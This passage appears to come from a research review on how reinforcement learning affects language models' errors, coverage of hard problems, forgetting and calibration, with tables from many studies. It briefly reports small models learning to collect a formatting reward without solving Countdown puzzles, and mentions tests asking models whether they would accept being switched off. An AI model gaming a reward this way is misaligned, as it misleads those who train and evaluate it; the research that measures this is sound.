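Better execution may raise accuracy so much because errors compound across steps. If a problem has eight steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem 43% of the time. Raising the rate per step to 97% increases this to 78%, without any new knowledge. The same improvement doesn't help on a problem that includes a step the model always gets wrong.

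Three changes to the task produced larger gains in pass@128: removing the misleading hints from the original training, reducing the number of possible actions, and using four times as many problems for reinforcement learning. Some problems remained unsolved even with more data. Qin and colleagues conclude that training can pass the limit if the model tries new actions and the lessons carry over to similar problems. They also caution that a task with so few states is easier to solve by repeated guessing than real mathematics is.

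Reinforcement learning left most errors on the hard problems uncorrected, and there is no sign that it made them worse. The published measurements cover only successes. However, the hint at each step favours certain actions, so a researcher could work out which wrong answers the hints encourage and check whether those answers became rarer or more common.

### Errors by structure in Countdown

In Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers and classified the answers by structure. An answer such as (A + B) ÷ (C − D) is balanced, because the main operation joins two parts of equal size. In A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the other operations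 are all on the right. The researchers represented the structures equally in the training data, so that differences in frequency would not be mistaken for differences in difficulty.

The table shows how often an answer of each shape was correct after training, for four-number puzzles in which the main operation is division.

| Numbers on each side of the division | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
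|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three on the left, one on the right | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One on the left, three on the right | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The right-heavy shape is probably harder because the model must write "A ÷" before working out what to divide by. The pattern for subtraction was similar in the smaller models, but the 7B model did slightly better with three numbers on the right than on the left. The percentages are based on the answers the model happened to write in each shape, so they do not measure its success rate on puzzles that require that shape.

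Unusually, this study includes a supervised comparison. Models trained on worked answers learned the shapes in a different order and did not have the same difficulty with right-heavy ones. The weakness therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning and not from the puzzles alone. Reinforcement learning did not correct the weakness, but the results do not show that it made right-heavy answers less reliable than they were in the base model.

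A check by Park and colleagues on a theorem-proving model suggests how such a weakness could grow. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of the model's supervised training data but 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same problems after reinforcement learning. If some theorems need a right-heavy proof, a model that avoids that structure would fail on them more often. Park and colleagues did not have the model from just before reinforcement learning, so they used the supervised data in its place. They do not report results for individual theorems.

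They also discarded unstable Countdown runs, leaving two of three runs for each of the smaller models. Some small models had learned to collect the 0.1 reward for correct formatting without solving the puzzle. Leaving such runs out is reasonable in a study of how skills develop, but a study of amplification would need to keep them.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test needs hard instances with a known main error before training, and it needs to measure that error afterwards.

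| Study | Known starting error | Hard instances | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsilivis and colleagues | Guessing | All about equally hard | Accuracy, length |
| Zhao and colleagues | Less accurate styles | Not separated | Accuracy and frequency of each style |
| Barzdukas and colleagues | One wrong letter per question | Rare, not hard | Accuracy, choice of character |
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | Keeping to the key | Yes | Exact probability of each tool |
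| Qin and colleagues | Reliance on hints | Yes, by success rate | Success rate, pass@128 |
| Park and colleagues | None planted | By structure | Share correct for each structure |

The chest puzzles come closest, but they have no supervised comparison, so any further training on mostly ordinary chests might have made the hammer rarer. They also offer only two tools, which leaves one possible wrong answer, so they cannot show whether scattered errors turn into a single repeated one.

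An experiment on sums of two three-digit numbers would be enough to fill both gaps. Here, a sum is hard if the tens column carries into the hundreds, and ordinary otherwise. Forgetting that carry makes the answer to a hard sum exactly 100 too small and doesn't affect ordinary sums. A small model would first learn from examples with the following mixture of answers.

| | Ordinary sums | Hard sums |
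|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60% | 2% |
| Planted wrong answer | 0% | 58% |
| Scattered wrong answers | 40% | 40% |

A second set of models would learn the same mixture with a different planted error, such as an answer 30 too large, which no method that works on ordinary sums would produce. If only the forgotten carry became more common during reinforcement learning, training on ordinary sums had probably strengthened a shortcut. If both errors became more common, training was probably strengthening whatever answer was already most likely.

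Reinforcement learning would use a group of eight attempts at each problem, with answers checked exactly, and hard sums would make up 5% of the problems. If the model starts with a 2% success rate on hard sums, about 15% of the groups on those sums would contain a right answer, so 100 such groups would require about 670 hard sums. Other versions could start at success rates of 0.2% and 10%. Each run should last several times as long as it takes for accuracy on ordinary sums to level off, to leave time for late corrections.

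The task has fewer than 2,000 possible answers, so a researcher could compute the model's probability for each one at regular intervals, without sampling. This would give exact values for the error rate, the concentration of errors and the model's confidence, on both training sums and held-out sums. The key figure is the probability of the planted answer. If it rose above 58%, training would have amplified the error.

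In the supervised control, a copy of each starting model would train on correct answers to the ordinary sums and to only those hard sums that the reinforcement learning run had solved. Training would stop when the copy matched that run's accuracy on ordinary sums. If the planted answer then increased more under reinforcement learning than in the control, neither higher accuracy nor different information about the hard sums could explain the difference. Another copy would be trained with random rewards to measure drift.

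Training ten starting models for each setting, each on its own random examples, would guard against the all-or-nothing outcomes in the chest puzzles. If further training had no consistent effect, the planted error would rise in nine or more of the ten only about 1% of the time. Testing three success rates and two kinds of error would require 60 starting models and 180 further runs. In the solution-tree task, the original training took about 3 minutes on one graphics processor and reinforcement learning took about 10. Even if each further run took four times as long as reinforcement learning did there, the whole experiment would take about five days on a single processor.

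## Which hard problems language models gain and lose

For real problems in mathematics and programming, researchers sample hundreds or thousands of answers to each problem, before and after training, and record which problems the model ever solves. They do this because they cannot compute the probability of every possible answer, as they could for three-digit sums. Most of these studies find that training makes many problems much easier for the model. The trained model also solves a few problems that it never solved before training, but it no longer solves a larger number that it once did. Researchers disagree about how real these losses are and whether better training would avoid them.

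### More accurate on fewer problems

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They tested the models on six sets of maths problems, ranging from school word problems to the AIME, as well as on programming problems and questions about images. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem.

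The trained models did better than the base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set 5% of the time, and training raises the success rate to 100% on half of the problems and cuts it to 0% on the other half. Accuracy rises from 5% to 50%, but pass@100 falls from 99.4% to 50%. The base model has the higher pass@k from k = 14 onwards. Qwen2.5-7B's success rates on Minerva moved in this direction. After training, the model solved more problems nearly every time and fewer problems occasionally, and there were more problems it never solved.

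In this example, the error rate on the half of the problems that the model loses rises only from 95% to 100%. A user who takes one answer per problem would barely notice, but one who can check answers and make a hundred attempts at each problem can no longer solve that half. A large fall in pass@k can therefore come from a small amount of error amplification on many problems.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

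| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss in coverage (the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts) came later. Models trained with five other algorithms had a pass@256 (coverage with 256 attempts) within about two points of the base model's, and three slightly exceeded it. Raising a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap in coverage, so reduced variety explains only part of it.

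### Lucky guesses

Some of the base model's extra successes may be luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to grade the reasoning. By this standard, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

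A reward for the answer alone can also improve the reasoning, because sound reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and the model reasons soundly in half of its attempts. The average reward is 0.55, so sound reasoning has an average advantage of +0.35 and flawed reasoning −0.35. This argument assumes large groups of attempts, because in a small group a lucky guess can be the only success, as in the angle problem that a model got right without any working. The argument also doesn't apply to problems where the model never reasons soundly.

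The stricter standard may also favour trained models because it treats incomplete reasoning as wrong, and base models often leave out steps. Part of the trained models' lead may therefore come from writing solutions out more fully.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On the school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base model also overtook the trained one on programming problems, where lucky guesses rarely pass the tests. Luck probably exaggerates the losses at very large numbers of attempts, but it does not explain all of them.

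### Longer training

Another reply is that most experiments train too briefly and on too narrow a range of problems. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ProRL reported that the trained model found solutions that sampling from the base model could not reach, and that it improved most where the base model had struggled.

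According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for drifting from the base model eventually outweighs the reward. To allow longer runs, ProRL periodically replaces the base model in this penalty with a recent copy of the trained model. It also resets the optimiser, the part of the training program that sets the size and direction of each update. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a follow-up to ProRL, extending a run without a reset caused a sudden drop in programming scores.

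Resetting the reference model to the latest copy of the model being trained allows training to continue, but it also removes the pull back towards the base model. A penalty based on the latest copy does not protect rare solutions which that copy has already lost.

### Problems gained and lost

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL and other trained models with their starting models problem by problem. It counted a problem as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. Most comparisons allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem, but the OLMo comparison allowed 256 and covered only maths. Four of the paper's authors had also worked on ProRL.

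| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Random sampling produces some gains and losses even if training changes nothing, but it should produce roughly equal numbers of each. A split as uneven as 175 to 48 would almost never arise by chance. The splits for Phi-4 and OLMo easily could, so those two rows are weak evidence of a net loss.

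The starting model usually could not solve the lost problems reliably. If the trained model fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem, its success rate is probably below about 0.04%, but the starting model's rate might have been only 0.1%. A loss this small barely affects someone who takes a single answer.

Results varied by task. On difficult graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both ProRL and its base model solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, ProRL still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts tested, which supports the paper's claim that training expanded what the model can solve. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the base model went from 4% to 40%. ProRL therefore solved about 30% of the leg-counting puzzles on nearly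 every attempt and almost never solved the rest.

Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, using the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same problems. The reinforcement learning method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows the problems gained and lost with 256 attempts each.

| Problem set | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
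| MATH-500 | 15 gained, 2 lost | 6 gained, 12 lost |
| Minerva | 28 gained, 18 lost | 12 gained, 34 lost |
| OlympiadBench | 49 gained, 25 lost | 25 gained, 61 lost |

With a single attempt on Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher, 40.8% to 36.0%. The comparison suggests that further training does not in itself cause a net loss of coverage. However, the comparison was not entirely even, because supervised training provides worked solutions, including some to problems the model could not have solved by sampling.

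### Forgetting during training

Comparing only the first and last models misses problems that a model learns to solve during training and then loses. For *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight checkpoints (copies of the model) from each training run and took one answer per problem from each checkpoint. They counted a problem as forgotten if an earlier checkpoint solved it but the last one did not. In three GRPO runs, models forgot 16% to 19% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench and 39% to 46% of the four-option science questions in GPQA.

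The method exaggerates forgetting because it counts a problem as solved if the model gets it right at any checkpoint, but as kept only if the model gets it right at the last one. A model that guessed at random at all eight checkpoints would get 90% of four-option questions right at least once and 25% right at the end, so its forgetting rate would be 65% even though it had learned nothing. Chance has less effect on problems with open answers, but it still matters, as Xu, Yan and colleagues found when they ran an untrained model twice.

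Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing equal numbers of attempts. They took 64 answers per problem, either all from the final model or eight from each of eight checkpoints. The answers from the eight checkpoints solved 19 percentage points more of the 2024 AIME, or about six more problems, and 4 points more of the 2025 AIME. Spreading the attempts would not have helped if the success rate on each problem had been the same at every checkpoint.

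Supervised training on the same problems produced even more apparent forgetting for all three models, so forgetting is not specific to reinforcement learning.

Wu and colleagues followed another DAPO run, with 256 attempts per problem at each checkpoint. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 OlympiadBench problems and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61. They compared every checkpoint with the same base-model results, so luck in those results would have inflated the losses at step 30 too and cannot explain why losses nearly tripled by step 300.

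Success rates give a finer measure than solved and unsolved. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, recorded the highest success rate that a model had reached so far on each problem. The rise from the starting rate to that peak is the attained gain, and the fall from the peak to the current rate is the unrecovered loss. Averaged over all problems,

change in accuracy = attained gain − unrecovered loss.

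For Qwen3-8B-Base on maths, standard training produced an attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5, so accuracy rose by only 10.7 points. Sampling noise accounts for part of both figures. If a problem's true success rate stays at 50% and researchers measure it with 64 samples at each of ten checkpoints, the highest measurement will average about 60%, which looks like a 10-point gain followed by a 10-point loss.

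The order of training examples appears to be one cause of forgetting. Shen and colleagues collected the correct solutions that had produced a positive training signal in reinforcement learning runs, then used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons and a lower pass@64 in five. Reinforcement learning gets a direct signal only from problems the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. The problems it learns from therefore change as the model improves, and shuffling mixes the earlier successes back in.

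### Keeping rare solutions

Shuffling requires solutions that a live run has not yet produced, but a run can reuse correct solutions it has already found. Shen and colleagues stored these solutions and added a small amount of supervised training on them, favouring problems with low success rates. With this replay, the unrecovered loss for Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 17.5 points to 4.5, and the model's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. Both runs used the same evaluation, so noise probably explains little of the original 17.5 points. Replay raised pass@64 in all eight settings tested.

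The largest improvement was on cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Standard training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from about 0.5% to 31.8%, then stalled because there were hardly any training puzzles left on which the model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. With replay, the model reached 58.6%. Even without replay, standard training expanded coverage on cryptarithms and on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, but it reduced coverage on maths and programming.

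Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the losses on continued training on problems that a model can already solve. If p is a problem's success rate, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is about 198 when p is 0.1% and practically zero when p is 12.5%. Raising the success rate on a problem the model already solves once in eight attempts therefore adds almost nothing to pass@256, but standard training continues to train the model on such problems.

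In a run that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems for 20 passes, accuracy on two hard test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% after the fifth pass, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss and given up little accuracy. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable within 256 attempts.

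Their own method concentrates on problems with few or no successes in eight attempts. It scores every wrong answer −1, without subtracting a group average, so a group of eight failures still changes the model. On the 2025 AIME, a model trained with this method solved 19 of 30 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for GRPO. On OlympiadBench, it matched the base model's pass@256 of 78.5%, while a plain policy gradient fell to 68.7%. However, its single-attempt accuracy there was lower than GRPO's, at 37.1% compared with 39.6%.

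In tests on one model family, Zhou likewise found that a method for protecting rarely solved problems did better mostly because models kept the ability to solve those problems. These results suggest that much of the shrinkage comes from the choice of training objective and schedule, and that developers could avoid that part.

### Reaching new problems

Keeping a model from losing problems it can already solve does not teach it to solve problems on which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore added a few solutions from a stronger model in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it did not solve in 256 attempts. They trained the model on the stronger model's solutions to these 20 problems, then continued with GRPO.

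This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three sets of maths problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, much less than in the longest run by Yue and colleagues. The gain cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the solutions added outside information.

Combining old problems can also produce new ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of problems so that solving one requires the answer to the other. After training on pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. These averages do not show how many of the chains the model could not solve before training.

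### What the base model can already do

Researchers sometimes disagree because they test models with different strengths. *Mirage or Method?* examines several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including that it works with random rewards, with the model's own majority vote as the answer key, or with a single training problem. The paper measures how well a model suits a task by its pass@k before training. The table shows accuracy after training with different rewards. BBH is a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, and SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

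| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.8% | 32.5% | 45.2% | 1.5% |
| Correct | 71.0% | 38.6% | 62.7% | 42.6% |
| Random | 57.5% | 26.8% | 32.7% | 10.2% |
| Majority vote | 69.4% | 37.7% | 33.6% | 2.8% |

Even random rewards improved Qwen at maths, where it was already strong. On BBH, random rewards and majority voting both made it err more often. The pattern has exceptions, since majority voting helped Llama with maths and random rewards helped Qwen a little with SynLogic. Correct rewards improved accuracy in all four columns, including on logic puzzles that Qwen had almost always failed. Results from Qwen models on maths, which make up much of the literature, are therefore a poor guide to weaker models or less familiar tasks.

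By late 2026, several papers treated the dispute as a question about the base model. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asks whether that model can produce a complete solution within a practical number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when given the steps separately. If it can produce complete solutions, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If it can do only the separate steps, the difficulty is combining them. If it cannot do the steps, it must first learn them. Qu explored the idea with artificial tasks and three small models, so whether its predictions hold for large models remains open.

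Hu and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey. In the controlled studies they cover, reinforcement learning extended the range of problems models could solve, but only if earlier training had taught the basic skills. The remaining errors then shifted towards mistakes in those skills. Another survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), also attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suited the task.

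*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improves behaviour by changing a model's final outputs rather than its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors. This is consistent with a model avoiding a mistake more often without losing the tendency to make it, although the result concerns only arithmetic.

### Frontier models in 2026

Nearly all of these counts come from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Much larger systems progressed rapidly on far harder problems in 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in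 March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

AI systems also solved open mathematical problems. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input. In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. A team of AI agents did the work under a mathematician's guidance, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026).

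These results show that AI progress on hard problems has continued past the level of the 2025 base models. They do not show that reinforcement learning expands what a given base model can solve, because the base models were improving too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A better base model may solve new problems before any reinforcement learning.

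A longer time horizon can also come from greater reliability alone. If a model completes 20-hour tasks 10% of the time, its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. Training that raises the rate to 50% extends the horizon to 20 hours, even though the original model would almost certainly have completed any of those tasks at least once in 50 attempts.

The mathematical results have a different limitation, since a proof counts as a success no matter how many attempts it took. Announcements of solved problems also do not list the problems that the model could no longer solve after training. Teams of agents, long working times, proof checkers and human guidance can all turn a rare success into a finished proof. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to compare the model before and after that training on a list of problems chosen in advance, with the same tools and number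 of attempts.

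## Repeated wrong answers, overconfidence and refusal

To determine whether training makes a model's errors more uniform or more confident, researchers need to examine its wrong answers and how often it answers when it should have declined. They cannot determine this from the number of problems it solves.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians split error into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this split to language models by asking the same question many times. They define

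error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

adding up each part over a whole set of questions. A value of 0 means that the model repeats all its errors, and a value near 1 means that nearly all the error comes from inconsistency.

One version of the measure is easy to compute by hand. Write each answer as a list of zeros with a single 1 for the chosen option, and let the error be the squared distance from the right answer's list. If p is the success rate and S is the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong answers, then

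bias² = (1 − p)² + S

variance = 1 − p² − S,

which add up to 2(1 − p), or twice the error rate.

In the worked example that introduced error amplification, training raised wrong answer A's share of the errors from 57% to 90%. Error-incoherence also rose, from 50% to 54.5%, because variance includes switching between right and wrong answers as well as between different wrong ones. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals its success rate. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 90%, even though its errors are completely concentrated.

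### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being switched off, as well as fixing software bugs from SWE-bench. They took at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and sampled three answers to each prompt.

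Errors were more incoherent on questions where the model's reasoning was longer on average. Accuracy was also lower on those questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. But among attempts at the same question, the longer half were substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. By contrast, raising the reasoning budget in a model's settings slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

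Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, their errors became less incoherent on easy MMLU questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. On those questions, bias fell faster than variance. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models' errors did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

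These results are evidence against the view that models mostly fail hard tasks in the same way every time. They are weaker evidence against repeated wrong answers, since a model that alternates between the right answer and the same wrong answer also counts as incoherent. They also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. An appendix compares the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3, but only on accuracy.

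The split between bias and variance affects how much repeated sampling can help. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and found that averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged but left the bias unchanged.

### Disputes over the measure

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that measuring incoherence as a ratio hides the size of the errors. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly reliable, yet nearly all of its error would count as incoherent. A broken model that always gives the same output would count as coherent. The post also argues that incoherence fell or stayed flat in most of the comparisons by model size, and that the word "incoherence" wrongly suggests a muddled pursuit of goals.

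One of the paper's authors replied that the word had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and call its relationship with model intelligence inconsistent. They defend the ratio because they want to study what errors look like separately from how often they occur. That is reasonable, but a study of amplification needs to report bias and variance separately, because the ratio can rise when variance grows or when bias shrinks.

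Difficulty may still confound the results on reasoning length. Some questions allow a plausible short argument for only one or two of the four options but a plausible long argument for all of them. Longer attempts at such a question would disagree more for reasons that have little to do with the model. Splitting attempts at the same question by length does not remove this effect. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that models reason longer on harder questions, but did not investigate what causes the trend.

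### Wrong answers before and after training

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers per question from two small Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. The answers became less varied at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model had never answered correctly.

Those questions are the most informative because nearly all the smaller model's answers to them were wrong both before and after training. Its success rate on them in the training set rose by only half a percentage point. A drop in variety there means that some wrong answers became more common in absolute terms, which is error amplification. The measurement does not show which ones, so the most common wrong answer after training may not have been the base model's most common one. Part of the drop in variety could also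 come from fewer unfinished or badly formatted answers.

The study's evidence that rare successes disappeared is weaker. The trained model never solved 16.7% of the test questions that the smaller base model solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. Chance alone could produce a share that large, because a model with a true success rate of 2 in 256 fails 256 new attempts in a row about 13% of the time.

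Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted the distinct answers that training runs produced and compared this with the count from an equal number of base model samples. On unsolved problems, the training runs produced fewer distinct answers. This loss of variety presumably spread from problems the model was learning to solve. However, the training runs and the base model may have left different problems unsolved, which could account for part of the difference.

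When a model repeats a wrong answer, it has usually repeated the reasoning behind it. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AIME problem that asks for the sum of all possible radii of a circle. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. In 32 attempts, Qwen3-8B answered 9 nine times because it discarded the larger radius, and 41 four times because it discarded the smaller one. It answered 0 six times because it allowed a negative radius to cancel a positive one. A language model then judged whether pairs of wrong attempts on many problems shared a basic mistake. On 94% of the problems, pairs with the same wrong answer were more likely to share one than pairs with different wrong answers.

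After training with DAPO, the model improved on about 80% of the problems in the quarter with the most varied wrong answers, and on a smaller share of those where its wrong answers were mostly the same. The trend also held among problems with no correct answer in 32 attempts. The exact update for a single question predicts the opposite, because it moves the model away from concentrated errors slightly faster than from varied ones. The trend probably arises because varied attempts are more likely to include an occasional correct answer, which matters much more than the mix of errors.

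Liu and colleagues also found that the number of different wrong answers per group dropped quickly during standard training. A more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers overall, so this drop does not show that the remaining errors became more concentrated.

Another test could be to measure how much majority voting improves on single-answer accuracy. If training only concentrated each question's answers on the one that was already most common, the vote's accuracy would stay the same and single-answer accuracy would move towards it, so the difference would shrink to zero. *TRUER* compares voting with pass@32 in models trained on their own majority votes, and finds that their samples still contain right answers that the vote misses. It makes this comparison only at the end of training, so it does not show whether training widened or narrowed the gap between voting and pass@32.

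### Wrong solutions that gain probability

Xu, Sang and colleagues tracked the model's confidence in its wrong solutions during training, using the quantity c, which is positive if training has made a solution more probable. Every 25 steps, they sampled 32 solutions to each held-out problem and recorded the share of wrong solutions with a positive c, and the average c among those.

A positive c comes partly from the sampling. The changed model tends to produce solutions that have become more probable, so c averages above zero over all of its own solutions after any change, even a random one. Also, c compares whole written solutions, so if a model adopts a new style of writing out its work, every solution in that style gains probability, even if no wrong final answer becomes more common. The measurements therefore show that training strengthened particular pieces of wrong reasoning, but they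 don't establish that any wrong answer became more frequent.

Their remedy is an asymmetric penalty, which leaves the rewards for right answers alone and multiplies the penalty for a wrong one by

1 + α log(1 + e^c).

With α = 1, the multiplier is about 3.1 for c = 2, 1.7 for c = 0 and 1.05 for c = −3. Training with this penalty reduced both the share of wrong solutions that gained probability and the size of their gains. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@32 was 93.5% before training, 91.3% after GRPO and 94.3% after GRPO with the asymmetric penalty. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 84.8%, 79.3% and 81.5%, so the penalty recovered less than half of the loss.

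It is less clear that the benefit comes from singling out overconfident errors. In practice, Xu, Sang and colleagues divide c by the number of tokens in the solution. A 500-token solution with a total c of 20 therefore has an average of 0.04 and a multiplier of 1.71, only slightly more than the 1.69 for a solution whose probability has not changed. Much of the effect could come from penalising all wrong answers more heavily. However, a variant that adds an extra penalty only when c is positive still reached 93.1% on the Qwen model.

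Liu and colleagues instead penalise wrong answers more when they are repeated within a group of sampled answers. Suppose eight of ten answers are wrong, with six identical and the other two different from each other. Their method raises the penalty on each of the six by about 9% and lowers it on each of the other two by about 26%. If all eight are identical, the penalty on each rises by 20%. Averaged over seven maths tests, Qwen3-8B scored 33.6% before training, 47.8% after DAPO and 54.1% after DAPO with this change. Of 64 problems that the base model had failed in all 32 attempts, the model trained with DAPO solved 22 at least once and the one trained with the modified version solved 30. These gains suggest that standard training does too little to remove repeated errors, whether or not it causes them.

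### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that pretraining should make a model calibrated over the meanings of its answers whenever it can predict which answers it is likely to give. Because the argument relies on the pretraining objective, it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, although it doesn't rule it out.

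*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during GRPO training and tested it on the 2024 AIME, with eight samples per problem. Reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning accuracy, but its average confidence rose steadily and its calibration error increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

Comparisons between released models are more mixed. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports the results below from a test on factual questions. Accuracy and calibration error cover only the questions that all the models in a group attempted, and the number of questions differs between groups.

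| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, supervised on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
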